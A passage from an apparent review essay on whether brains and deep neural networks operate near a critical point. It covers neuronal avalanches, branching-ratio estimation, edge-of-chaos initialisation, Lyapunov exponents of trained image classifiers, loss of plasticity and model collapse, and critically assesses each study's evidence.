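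Neurons that respond to a shared, slowly changing signal, such as the animal's arousal, can produce both Zipf's law and power-law avalanches even if they do not excite one another. A network can therefore have the statistics of a critical system even though no activity spreads through it.

### What a sample of neurons can reveal

An electrode array records at most a few thousand of the millions of neurons in a region of cortex. If an avalanche passes through unrecorded neurons, the recording has a gap, and one long avalanche appears as several short ones. The obvious way to estimate σ is to compare activity in one time bin with activity in the next. This estimate is also too low, because many of the neurons that a recorded spike activates go unrecorded.

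Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann found a way around this problem. In a branching process with steady input, the effect of present activity on activity k steps later is proportional to σ^k. Recording only some of the neurons multiplies this effect by the same constant b for every k. If b is 0.1 and σ is 0.98, the measured effect is 0.098 after one step and 0.096 after two. The ratio of these two numbers gives the correct σ, 0.98, whereas using the first number alone would make activity seem to die out almost at once.

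This method gave values of σ around 0.98 for steps of 4 milliseconds when applied to spikes from the cortex of rats, cats and monkeys. At that value, the effect of an input fades over about 200 milliseconds, and each spike from outside leads to about 50 spikes in total. Priesemann and colleagues call this subcritical state the reverberating regime. They argue that it keeps a safety margin from runaway activity and lets each area adjust how long the effects of its inputs last. The estimate assumes a steady input, however. A slowly changing input can lengthen the correlations and push the estimate of σ towards 1.

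Local field potentials avoid some of the sampling problem because each one averages over many neurons. However, neighbouring electrodes pick up some of the same neurons, so their signals are correlated even when activity does not spread between them. Priesemann and colleagues showed in simulations that this overlap can produce a power law in a system that is not critical. Beggs and Plenz had partly checked for such an effect by leaving out electrodes so that the remaining ones were 0.4 or 0.6 millimetres apart, and widening the bins to match. The exponent stayed between 1.49 and 1.55. Their cultures may well have been close to critical, but the overlap makes power laws in field potentials weaker evidence of criticality than they once seemed.

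Input from outside may explain why an isolated slice and an intact brain differ. If average activity is A, and each step brings an input h, then A = σA + h, or

σ = 1 − h/A.

If homeostatic plasticity holds the activity A at a fixed level, a culture in a dish, which receives almost no input, must raise σ close to 1 to maintain that level. If 2 per cent of the activity comes from outside, σ settles at 0.98. Priesemann and colleagues confirmed in simulations of spiking neurons that one homeostatic rule produces bursts when input is weak, nearly critical activity when it is a little stronger, and the reverberating regime when it is stronger still. On this account, the brain regulates its firing rate, and the amount of input then determines how far the brain is from the critical point.

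Supporters of criticality can reply with the theory of quasi-criticality. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2026) explains that input rules out exact criticality, but that for each strength of input, susceptibility still peaks at some value of the control parameter. The theory predicts that exponents will shift as input grows while still roughly satisfying the crackling-noise relation. This would account for exponents that vary between species, between animals and within one animal over time.

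A σ of 0.98 is consistent both with the view that cortex sits at the peak of susceptibility and with the view that it is kept below that peak. To distinguish between them, an experimenter would have to hold the input fixed, vary the strength of the connections and see whether the response was already at its maximum. Analyses of thousands of individual neurons across the mouse brain also fit either view, because in them every area is near the edge of instability but some areas are closer than others.

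### Criticality as a set point

Hengen and Shew (2025), in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, make the broadest case for criticality. They argue that development, plasticity and homeostasis all tune the healthy brain to the same critical state. From a meta-analysis of 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024, they conclude that a long-running controversy in the field stems from a simple choice of method unrelated to the underlying dynamics. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain".

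The meta-analysis may well reconcile measurements that had seemed to conflict. It is weaker evidence that brains operate near a critical point, because pooling many datasets reduces random error but does not remove any bias in the tests. If non-critical networks can also pass a test, 143 passes are not much more informative than a few.

A more specific prediction is that people whose brains are further from the critical point should think less well. Müller, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Critical dynamics predicts cognitive performance and provides a common framework*, tested this with electrodes that surgeons had placed inside the skulls of 104 people with epilepsy. They measured how long the power of fast electrical activity, a good proxy for local firing, stayed correlated with its own past, rather than using avalanches. In their model of 1,024 neurons, this correlation time was longest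 at the critical point and shorter on both sides.

Correlation times were shorter during slow-wave activity, during the brief abnormal discharges that occur between seizures, and on higher doses of medication. In the larger group of patients, the average fell from 0.53 to 0.45 seconds during slow waves. The 81 patients in this group had also taken tests of language, attention, working memory and verbal memory. Müller and colleagues made 102 comparisons between correlation time and impairment, across different brain regions and recording days. Twenty were significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with about five expected by chance, and 11 remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. No other feature of the recordings predicted impairment after this correction.

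Correlation times do seem to be linked to cognition, but whether they indicate closeness to criticality depends on the model. Many processes have long correlation times without being near a phase transition. A short correlation time also cannot show whether a brain is subcritical or supercritical, and Müller and colleagues leave that question open for the abnormal discharges. The patients all had drug-resistant epilepsy, and they had taken the tests an average of almost seven months before the recordings. Even if the interpretation is right, the finding is that being closer to the critical point is associated with better performance, which could also be true of a slightly subcritical cortex like the one Priesemann describes. Müller and colleagues caution that moving a patient closer to the critical point might make seizures more likely.

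### Recovery after the closing of an eye

None of these results shows that the brain returns to a critical point by itself after a disturbance. In the picrotoxin experiment, the power law returned only after Beggs and Plenz removed the drug.

Ma, Turrigiano and colleagues (2019) ran a better test in *Cortical Circuit Dynamics Are Homeostatically Tuned to Criticality In Vivo*. They recorded spikes in the visual cortex of freely moving rats continuously for nine days. They tracked the distance from criticality using the gap between the measured exponent γ and the value that the crackling-noise relation predicts. Under normal conditions the gap stayed small in both light and darkness. Closing one eye widened the gap sharply, but the network returned to its earlier state over the next 48 hours even though the eye remained shut.

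The network moved away from criticality before firing rates fell, and it recovered more than 30 hours before they did. The measure of criticality was therefore not simply tracking the firing rate, and a rule that only held the rates of excitatory neurons steady would not explain the recovery. Simulations by Ma and colleagues suggested that changes in inhibitory connections restored the critical state. This resembles the model in which inhibitory plasticity stabilised a network's responses, though the recordings did not measure the synapses directly.

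A faster recovery occurs in turtles. Woodrow Shew and colleagues recorded activity in a turtle's visual cortex with the eye still attached to the brain. At first, a strong visual stimulus produced activity that did not fit the scaling laws of a critical system. The activity fit them again after the network adapted to the stimulus.

The experiment on rats best supports self-organisation in living brains, because the network recovered while the disturbance was still present. Touboul and Destexhe's objection applies here too, since a network can satisfy the crackling-noise relation without being critical. But this does not explain why the cortex stopped satisfying the relation when the eye was closed and satisfied it again two days later. Some collective property of the network must have changed and recovered, but it may not have been nearness to a critical point. Estimating σ by Wilting and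 Priesemann's method throughout those two days would help to show whether it was, as would testing a disturbance that pushed the cortex to the other side of the transition.

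## How signals travel through a deep network before training

Researchers can set every weight in an artificial network before training, usually at random, which they cannot do with the connections in a living cortex. They therefore set the control parameter directly and can calculate which phase the network starts in. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) gives this calculation for very wide networks. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) then showed that the phase limits how deep a network can be and still learn.

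Both groups studied fully connected networks with N neurons in each layer. They drew each weight from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, from a Gaussian with variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the weighted sum about the same size however wide the layer is. The control parameters are σ_w² and σ_b². The non-linear function φ is usually tanh, an S-shaped curve that is almost a straight line of slope 1 near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Layers correspond to the time steps in an avalanche.

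### The strength of one signal

Let z be a neuron's sum before it passes through φ, and let q be the variance of z across a layer. Each sum in the next layer adds up N independent random terms and a bias. Its variance is therefore σ_w² times the average of φ(z)² over the current layer, plus σ_b². In a very wide layer, this average is almost the same in every random network, so the mean-field approximation replaces it with its expected value E:

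q_next = σ_w² E[φ(√q x)²] + σ_b²,

where x is a Gaussian number with variance 1.

With no bias and weak signals, tanh z is close to z and the rule reduces to q_next = σ_w² q. Over 100 layers, this variance shrinks about 37,600-fold at σ_w² = 0.9 and stays constant at σ_w² = 1. At σ_w² = 1.1 it would grow almost 14,000-fold if tanh did not level off. The variance at σ_w² = 1 is nearly constant only for very weak signals, because the curvature of tanh removes about 2q² per layer. A signal that starts at q = 0.01 falls to a third of that over 100 layers.

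If there is any bias, or if σ_w² is above 1, the variance settles at a steady value q*, often within about four layers. After that, the strength of the signal doesn't depend on the input, so any information that reaches deeper layers must lie in how the responses to different inputs compare.

### The edge of chaos

Poole and colleagues therefore followed two inputs through the same network and calculated the correlation C between their sums in each layer. Once both signals have settled at q*, the correlation changes according to

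C_next = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²)/q*,

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian numbers with variance q* and correlation C. Identical inputs stay identical, so C = 1 always maps to itself. The fate of two slightly different inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point:

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* x)²],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Each layer multiplies a small difference 1 − C by χ₁, much as each step of a branching process multiplies activity by σ. When χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where all inputs converge and the output is nearly the same for any image. When χ₁ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where even very similar inputs move apart until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1. In both phases, a deep enough network loses track of how similar its inputs were.

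The boundary, χ₁ = 1, is the edge of chaos. The largest Lyapunov exponent λ0 is zero there, because in a very wide network it equals half the logarithm of χ₁. For tanh, the edge is a curve that starts at σ_w² = 1 with no bias and passes through σ_w² = 1.76 at σ_b² = 0.05. A larger bias pushes neurons towards the flat ends of tanh, so the weights must be larger to keep χ₁ at 1.

### How deep a network can be

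Away from the edge, the gap between the correlation and its final value shrinks as e^(−ℓ/ξ), where ℓ is the number of layers and ξ is the depth over which information about similarity survives. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/ln χ₁, which is 9.5 layers at χ₁ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers at χ₁ = 0.99, and at the edge ξ is infinite. Each layer also multiplies the gradient's squared size by χ₁ as the gradient passes backwards through the same weights, so the gradient vanishes in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic phase.

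Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The networks could learn if their depth was no more than about 6ξ. This limit held for both datasets and for two training algorithms, though the theory does not explain the factor of six.

They also tested the theory with dropout, which silences randomly chosen neurons. Two copies of the same input then pass through different sets of neurons, so they no longer stay identical and the critical point disappears. The gradient can still keep its size, but ξ is finite for every choice of weights. Silencing 1 per cent of neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, as predicted from ξ. Trainable depth therefore depends on preserving the relation between inputs, not only on avoiding vanishing gradients.

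Being on the edge is not enough for good training, however. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) reports that training becomes less efficient further along the edge, where tanh saturates. The curvature of φ also reduces 1 − C by κ(1 − C)² per layer, where κ grows with the bias and is about 0.23 at σ_b² = 0.09. With this κ, if one pair of inputs starts with 1 − C = 0.1 and another with 0.01, the values after 100 layers are 0.030 and 0.008, so a tenfold difference has shrunk to less than fourfold.

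Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, calculated that a very wide network of depth L treats all inputs alike and learns slowly if κL is too small. If κL is too large, the network treats every pair of different inputs as equally unrelated and generalises poorly. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, measured how much information about similarity survives in tanh networks and found that this amount starts to fall when κL reaches about 2.

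### Critical by design

Engineers were placing networks near this boundary before the theory existed. The standard initialisation rules, named after Yann LeCun, Xavier Glorot and Kaiming He, set σ_w² so that the average squared signal stays level from layer to layer. With no bias, the right value is 1 for tanh and 2 for ReLU, because ReLU replaces negative sums with zero and so discards half of the squared signal on average.

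Other common designs have a similar effect. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, so signals and gradients can bypass the block's weights. A normalisation layer rescales activations to a chosen mean and spread, which keeps their size from drifting. Schoenholz and colleagues count both among the indirect ways to favour deep signal propagation, and *Mean Field Residual Networks* (2017) extends the mean-field theory to networks with skip connections. The choice of φ can also serve as a control parameter. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026), each neuron uses one of two functions at random, and test performance is best near the theoretically critical mixture.

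All of this is tuned criticality, because nothing in an untrained network corrects a poor choice of initial settings. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, defaults to the equivalent of σ_w² = 1/3, which cuts a signal's variance to a third at every layer. With this setting, Caesar's 32-layer tanh networks reached only 11 per cent accuracy on MNIST, about the same as guessing. With LeCun's rule, they reached 94 per cent. Networks with 96 layers reached 71 per cent with LeCun's rule and 89 per cent at a point further along the edge of chaos, though some of that improvement came from scaling the first layer differently.

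The right setting also depends on width. In a network of finite width, each layer multiplies a small difference by a slightly random factor. If the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average difference over many networks stays the same, but in a typical network the difference shrinks by 1 per cent every two layers. Networks that are critical according to the mean-field formula are therefore slightly ordered in practice. Caesar calculates that, at width 64 and σ_b² = 0.05, the squared distance between two inputs typically shrinks 14-fold over 100 layers. To prevent this, σ_w² must be larger by about 8/N.

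### Avalanches that run through the layers

Ghavasieh and colleagues looked for avalanches at the start of the edge of chaos, near σ_w² = 1 with no bias. Tanh neurons do not switch on and off, so the researchers defined an avalanche by the strength of the whole signal, √q. An avalanche's duration is the number of layers before the strength first falls below that of the input. Its size is the total excess over the input strength in those layers, multiplied by √N.

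Ghavasieh and colleagues used networks with 3,000 layers and widths from 25 to 1,000. They collected about four million avalanches, drawing new weights after every 5,000 inputs. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations over more than two. The exponents extrapolated to very wide networks were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. At width 1,000, the crackling-noise relation gave γ = 1.59, the avalanche profiles collapsed best at 1.58, and a direct fit gave 1.53. The researchers identify these values with those of Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet as its domains flip.

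To find these power laws, they further tuned σ_w² for each width, scanning values slightly above 1 and keeping the one that gave the straightest distributions. The straightness is therefore not independent evidence that the networks were critical. However, the correction to σ_w² did shrink from 0.03 at width 25 to 0.001 at width 1,000, as expected of a finite-size effect.

### Susceptibility and learning

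The same group asked which networks can learn. They used a susceptibility, the rate at which the steady signal strength √q* rises with σ_w². With no bias, q* is close to ½(1 − 1/σ_w²) just above the boundary, so √q* is zero at σ_w² = 1, about 0.07 at 1.01 and 0.10 at 1.02. It rises most steeply at the boundary, where the susceptibility is infinite. Bias feeds some signal into every layer and smooths out the transition, so the susceptibility has only a finite peak, which gets lower as the bias increases and eventually disappears. The line of peaks meets the edge of chaos only at σ_w² = 1 with no bias.

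Ghavasieh and colleagues trained networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons, starting from many combinations of σ_w² and σ_b². As σ_b² increased, the range of σ_w² that allowed learning narrowed and moved to higher values. The position of the susceptibility peak correlated with the onset of trainability at 98 per cent on MNIST and 99 per cent on CIFAR-10. The logarithm of the peak's height also correlated with the width of the trainable range, at 83 and 58 per cent respectively. When σ_b² reached about 0.006, the MNIST networks could not learn at any σ_w² tested, even though the edge of chaos continues to much larger values of σ_b².

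Their explanation is that the edge of chaos preserves only the correlation between inputs, while the strength of each signal can still quickly settle to a value that does not depend on the input. Susceptibility measures how much the signal responds to changes in the weights, and a network learns by changing its weights.

The correlations of 98 and 99 per cent are weaker support for this explanation than they appear. The edge of chaos also moves to higher σ_w² as the bias increases, so its position would probably correlate strongly with the onset of trainability too. The failure to learn at larger biases is better evidence, because the edge of chaos alone does not predict it. But compression of the differences between inputs could also explain it. By Caesar's measure, a 96-layer tanh network on the edge reaches its limit at a σ_b² of about 0.002, and a 300-layer network would reach it at a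 smaller σ_b². Both explanations favour a small bias and a σ_w² slightly above 1. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to change the susceptibility while keeping κL fixed.

The experiments also used a single learning rate and measured accuracy on the training images, so they test whether a network can learn, not how well it generalises.

Real inputs move these networks further from exact criticality. Programmers usually rescale data to a typical strength of about 1, ten times the input strength in the avalanche experiment. Stronger inputs lowered the susceptibility peak and moved it to higher σ_w². The straightest power laws occurred near σ_w² = 1.005 for inputs of strength 0.1, 1.025 for strength 1 and 1.05 for strength 1.7. Ghavasieh and colleagues therefore call the networks quasi-critical, a term they also use for brains that receive constant input.

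### Residual networks

Ghavasieh and colleagues also tested three untrained ResNets, image-recognition networks built from blocks with skip connections. They counted every operation as a layer, which gave depths of 60, 158 and 464. Because signal strength varies greatly between operations, they gave each layer its own threshold, based on the average and standard deviation of signal strength in that layer.

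The size and duration exponents implied a γ of about 2, as in a critical branching process, and changed little when the threshold was raised. This evidence is weaker than that for fully connected networks because the power laws were less clear, the largest avalanches departed from the expected scaling, and durations could not exceed a few hundred steps.

A separate test varied a control parameter, the scale to which normalisation layers set their outputs. Susceptibility peaked at a scale of about 1, which is also the usual starting value. In earlier experiments by other researchers, networks trained well at scales between about 0.1 and 1, and less well above 1, so the peak lies at the upper end of the trainable range. In the fully connected networks, too, the peak marked the point where training began to succeed. High susceptibility seems to mark the boundary of the trainable region, but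 a network may learn best some distance inside it.

### A random walk or a collective effect

The exponents 1.34 and 1.53 are close to 4/3 and 3/2, the values for the excursions of an unbiased random walk. *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghavasieh, 2025) explains why. When the signal is weak and the network has no bias terms, each layer multiplies q by σ_w² times the average of N squared Gaussian numbers. The logarithm of q therefore takes an independent random step at each layer, with a standard deviation of √(2/N), or about 0.045 at width 1,000. The steps average zero when σ_w² is about 1 + 1/N, of the same order as the values found by searching for straight power laws. An avalanche is the run of layers before this walk falls back below its starting point.

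The avalanches do identify the boundary between fading and growing signals, because the random walk has no drift only there. But they don't show that many neurons act collectively, as grains do in a sandpile, because a linear network would produce the same walk. Passing the crackling-noise and shape-collapse tests doesn't show this either, since random walks pass both.

Villegas, di Santo and colleagues (2019), in *Timeseries thresholding and the definition of avalanche size*, question whether such excursions should count as avalanches. Activity in a branching process can die out completely, whereas a random walk only crosses a chosen threshold. The steps of the walk also get smaller as the network gets wider. Ghavasieh calculates that the fluctuations persist in an infinitely wide network only if the distance from the critical point shrinks faster than 1/N, so wider networks need finer tuning.

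The exponents also depend on φ. Ghavasieh constructed a function for which, when the signal is weak, the noise in q is proportional to √q instead of q, as it is when many independent units branch. The exponents became 3/2 and 2, the same as those of the branching process. The simulation followed only q from layer to layer, not the individual neurons.

Tamai and colleagues provide better evidence of collective criticality. They studied the difference between two inputs, 1 − C. If this difference reaches zero, it stays there, like activity that has died out. In fully connected networks with 50 to 400 neurons per layer, the average difference followed a single curve when they rescaled both the difference and the depth according to the width, as finite-size scaling requires.

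Tamai and colleagues then studied convolutional networks, in which each neuron receives input only from a small patch of the previous layer, so a difference has to spread from patch to patch. The data collapsed onto a single curve when rescaled with the exponents of directed percolation, a standard model of activity that spreads between neighbours and can die out. Near the critical point, the steady difference grows as a power of the distance from that point. The power is 1 in a very wide fully connected network, but the convolutional data fitted 0.28 in one dimension and 0.58 in two. A single random walk would not depend on the number of dimensions in this way. The main weakness is that the researchers chose the critical weight variance to give a good collapse, and even then the one-dimensional data departed from the curve at variances slightly below the critical value.

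These results all describe networks with random weights. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect trained networks to stay near criticality, because a task has its own characteristic scales and learning the task moves the network away from the critical point.

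## What training does to signal propagation and accuracy

Training changes every weight in a network, so a network that starts at the edge of chaos may not stay there. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) argues that successful networks nevertheless end up close to criticality. It reports that more accurate image-recognition networks are nearer the critical point, that moving a network towards this point raises accuracy, and that two known training failures are departures from it. Christian Meisel also co-wrote the spike-timing model and the study of epilepsy patients discussed earlier.

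### Two measures for a trained network

The mean-field formulas assume random weights, which a trained network no longer has. Vock and Meisel therefore measure its response directly. They average the absolute values of the numbers in the input, do the same for the output, and define the branching parameter as the ratio

σ = a_out/a_in.

Their second measure uses the input–output Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Its largest singular value, Λ0, is the factor by which the network stretches the small change to which it is most sensitive. Averaging this growth over L layers gives the largest Lyapunov exponent:

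λ0 = (ln Λ0)/L.

If a change of 0.01 to the input of a ten-layer network can alter the output by at most 0.05, then Λ0 is 5 and λ0 is 0.16. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) showed that the exponent λ0 varies from input to input and forms ridges in input space. A single λ0 for the whole network does not show this variation. A classifier must be sensitive somewhere, because its answer has to change between similar images of different classes.

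Both measures also depend on factors unrelated to a phase. Doubling all the weights and biases in the final layer doubles every output score, so the same class still has the highest score and accuracy stays the same. But σ doubles and λ0 rises by (ln 2)/L. And because σ is calculated from only the two ends of the network, activity could explode in the early layers, shrink in the later ones and still give σ = 1.

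Depth matters too. A network with Λ0 = 100 has a λ0 of 0.46 if it has 10 layers and 0.046 if it has 100. Even at the mean-field edge of chaos, λ0 is exactly zero only in the limit of infinite depth. Take a very wide linear network with L random weight matrices of equal width and σ_w² = 1. An average small change keeps its length, but the most sensitive one still grows, and random matrix theory gives

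Λ0² = (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L.

This makes λ0 about 0.69 for one layer, 0.17 for ten and 0.03 for a hundred, though the values vary with layer shape. A slightly positive λ0 is therefore weak evidence that a network is in the chaotic phase.

### Eighty image-recognition networks

Vock and Meisel measured 80 networks from TorchVision, a public library of trained models. The networks ranged from early convolutional networks to recent designs, all trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. All had a positive λ0 and were therefore supercritical by this measure. Newer networks were more accurate (the rank correlation with year was 0.72) and closer to criticality. The correlation with year was −0.46 for λ0 and −0.37 for the distance |1 − σ|, and both quantities fell more than tenfold over the decade.

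Newer networks are also larger. To separate the effects of size and dynamics, Vock and Meisel fitted regressions that gave each of 21 architecture families its own baseline accuracy. The criticality measures, alone or together, explained 32 to 50 per cent of the variance in accuracy. The numbers of parameters and modules explained 7 to 20 per cent. All four measures together explained about 60 per cent, and the family baselines raised the total above 87 per cent.

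The comparison favours λ0 somewhat, because its definition already includes the number of modules. Vock and Meisel also checked Λ0, which does not include depth in this way, and found that it predicted accuracy too. Their regressions did not include the year of release. If λ0 and accuracy were related only because both changed over time, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with year, about −0.33, which would explain roughly 11 per cent of the variance. Time alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but differences in training methods and between families still could.

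A second comparison holds the architecture fixed. In 2021 TorchVision began to release new weights for existing architectures, trained with an improved recipe. Accuracy rose by a median of 2.81 percentage points, while |1 − σ| fell by a median of 0.10 and Λ0 by 0.27. The middle half of the changes in Λ0 spanned 17.7, so the median change was tiny compared with the variation between networks. A new recipe also changes several things at once. One common technique, label smoothing, trains a network to be about 90 per cent sure of the right answer rather than completely sure. This limits the output scores directly, which could lower σ and λ0 without changing how signals travel through the rest of the network.

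### Penalising distance from criticality

Correlations across finished networks cannot show what would happen if λ0 changed. Vock and Meisel therefore added a term to the loss:

L = L_CE + α(λ_t − λ0)².

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the right answer. The second term penalises distance from a target exponent λ_t, and α sets its strength. Gradient descent can lower both terms together. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) had already penalised the squares of Lyapunov exponents in recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs. The largest exponent reached targets of −1, −0.5 and 0 within 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Applying the penalty for short periods was enough to improve training.

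Vock and Meisel trained a network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 tanh neurons on MNIST, starting from four standard initialisations. With cross-entropy alone, every network was supercritical. The added term brought λ0 close to zero and raised accuracy in all four cases. In a conference abstract, *Critical dynamics improve performance in deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) reported a gain of up to 0.8 per cent. Accuracy was highest when λ0 was near zero and α was moderate.

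This experiment supports a causal effect of the penalty, but the effect may not involve a phase transition. Lowering λ0 makes a network less sensitive to small changes in an image, and researchers have long penalised the Jacobian to reduce this sensitivity and improve generalisation. Lowering λ0 too far should reduce accuracy, because a network that barely responds to its input cannot separate the classes. An intermediate optimum would therefore be expected with or without a phase transition. Vock and Meisel tried a coarse grid of targets (−0.2, 0 and 0.2), which correspond to Λ0 values of about 0.55, 1 and 1.8 in a network with three weight matrices. They compared the penalty with plain cross-entropy, so the experiment does not show that it works better than another way of reducing sensitivity.

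It is also unclear whether such a shallow network has a phase transition to approach. Vock and Meisel demonstrated the transition in untrained networks with 1,000 layers, where the critical weight strength fell roughly as N^(−0.545), with N the number of neurons per layer. Most of this fall is the N^(−0.5) decrease in the spread of the weights that mean-field theory already requires, although Vock and Meisel describe it as a finite-size effect.

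### Learning 2,000 tasks in a row

Networks that train on one task after another often become slower to learn, or stop learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, which is distinct from forgetting earlier tasks. Vock and Meisel used a test by Dohare and colleagues in which a network learns to distinguish two ImageNet classes, then two others, and so on through 2,000 tasks of 250 epochs each.

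Under ordinary training, accuracy declined and λ0 rose well above zero. Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used neurons, preserved accuracy and held λ0 closer to zero. The criticality loss worked equally well. Vock and Meisel plotted accuracy against λ0 and found that the results of both methods fell on the same curve. They concluded that distance from criticality is the common control parameter.

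λ0 tracks accuracy along a single curve under two quite different treatments, but anything else that both treatments affect could produce the same curve. The obvious candidate is growth in the weights. In *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) attribute loss of plasticity to this growth, without invoking a phase transition. As training stretches some directions much more than others, the gradients from different examples become nearly parallel, and the network can change in fewer ways. In their simplest example, the first task leaves a tiny weight a on the only path that the second task needs. Every useful gradient is then proportional to a, so the network barely starts to learn the second task. Keeping the largest singular value of each layer near 1 preserved plasticity in residual networks and vision transformers.

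Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, argue that all the singular values of every layer should stay near 1, because if one layer expands signals and the next contracts them, the pair can look balanced from end to end while the signals in between are distorted. λ0 has a similar limitation, because it describes only the most stretched direction of the whole network. A Jacobian whose largest singular value is 1 and whose others are all 0.01 has λ0 = 0, but it shrinks differences between inputs a hundredfold in every other direction. On three supervised tests, Rosseau and colleagues' methods outperformed earlier ones that control only part of the spectrum, though narrowly on one test. They did not test the criticality loss.

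Two other explanations for the loss of plasticity don't rely on criticality. *SingularClip* (2026) attributes it to a growing imbalance between singular values, which weakens the gradient when a new task depends on directions with small singular values. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) show in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that gradient descent can become trapped when neurons saturate or become copies of each other. Resetting neurons would let it escape, which may be why continual backpropagation works. One could test these explanations against criticality by holding λ0 at zero while letting the other singular values spread out, and checking whether the network stays plastic.

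### A model trained on its own output

Model collapse is the decline in quality when generative models train on the output of earlier models. Following Shumailov and colleagues, Vock and Meisel studied it in a variational autoencoder. This network has an encoder, which compresses an image into a code of 20 numbers, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The first model learned from MNIST, and each later model learned only from images its predecessor had produced from random codes.

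The networks began slightly supercritical, and λ0 approached zero between about the 15th and 25th generations. It then dropped abruptly below zero. At the same point, the images stopped varying, and a classifier trained to read digits from them fell to 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. When the criticality loss was applied to both encoder and decoder, the classifier was still 94.7 per cent accurate after 40 generations.

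That is a large practical gain, but describing the collapse as a transition to the subcritical phase is close to circular. If the decoder produces the same image for every code, small changes to the code don't alter the output, so the Jacobian is zero and λ0 is minus infinity by definition. The ordinary networks were also nearest to λ0 = 0 just before they collapsed, so being near the critical value did not protect them. The criticality loss probably works because a network with λ0 near zero has to respond to its input, which rules out a constant image. A positive target for λ0, or a direct penalty on low variation between images, might work as well. Vock and Meisel varied the strength of the criticality loss in this experiment but kept the target at zero.

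### A homeostatic rule and gradient descent

The criticality loss requires a designer to choose λ_t and a program to compute a property of the whole network. Vock and Meisel removed both requirements in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, which adapts Bornholdt and Rohlf's rule by changing the strength of links instead of adding and removing them. A neuron counts as active if its output varies across a batch of images at least as much as the pixels do on average. After each batch, the program checks a random half of the neurons and adjusts 1 per cent of each one's incoming weights, shrinking them by a fixed step if the neuron is active and growing them by the same step if it is inactive. They also redefined σ using variation across the batch, so that a neuron with a large but constant output no longer counts as active.

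Vock and Meisel applied the rule to networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 neurons, without training them on a task. They scaled the starting weights by factors from 0.25 to 2, so that signals died out in some networks and grew in others. Self-organisation requires convergence from both kinds of starting point, and all the networks converged to σ = 1, a λ0 near zero and the same average weight strength.

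The result for σ partly follows from the choice of threshold. The rule moves every neuron towards the activity of the input, so the output should end up about as active as the input. The result for λ0 is more informative, since the rule uses no measure of sensitivity to small changes. This result may still depend on the threshold, because in mean-field theory a network without biases needs larger weights to sustain a stronger signal. A higher threshold would therefore probably make the network supercritical.

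The outcome changed when Vock and Meisel added a task. They trained networks with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each on MNIST and followed each SGD step with a homeostatic step. SGD alone steadily raised λ0 into the supercritical phase and produced the most accurate networks. Larger homeostatic steps kept λ0 closer to zero, but each increase lowered accuracy.

To see why, Vock and Meisel compared the directions of the SGD and homeostatic updates. An update changes all the weights, so it can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosines were small and negative, and became more negative as the homeostatic steps grew. The homeostatic rule therefore partly undid what SGD had done and otherwise moved the weights in unrelated directions.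 Some of the negative alignment may result from the conflict, since SGD tends to reverse any random change that has just made the network worse.

On this evidence, ordinary training does not bring a network to criticality. SGD has no feedback that returns λ0 to zero. Where λ0 stays near zero, the cause is the network's design, its training recipe or an added rule. The homeostatic rule provides this feedback, but it interferes with learning.

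The two MNIST experiments also show that λ0 does not determine accuracy by itself. Both interventions brought λ0 close to zero, but accuracy rose with the criticality loss and fell with the local homeostatic rule. The loss combines task performance and criticality in one gradient, whereas the homeostatic rule changes randomly chosen weights without regard to the task. Vock and Meisel suggest adding a signal about task performance to the homeostatic rule.

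### Evidence from other groups

Several years earlier, Feng, Zhang and Lai (2019) had linked accuracy to the edge of chaos, using a different definition, in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. They gave each network a late layer the same size as its input, fed that layer's output back in repeatedly, and checked whether two nearly identical inputs ended in the same state. A fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing had its lowest test loss after seven epochs, near the edge of chaos, and began to overfit once it became chaotic. Residual networks started out chaotic and moved towards the edge as they became more accurate. Very deep DenseNets, another type of network, stayed chaotic unless the researchers added dropout and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

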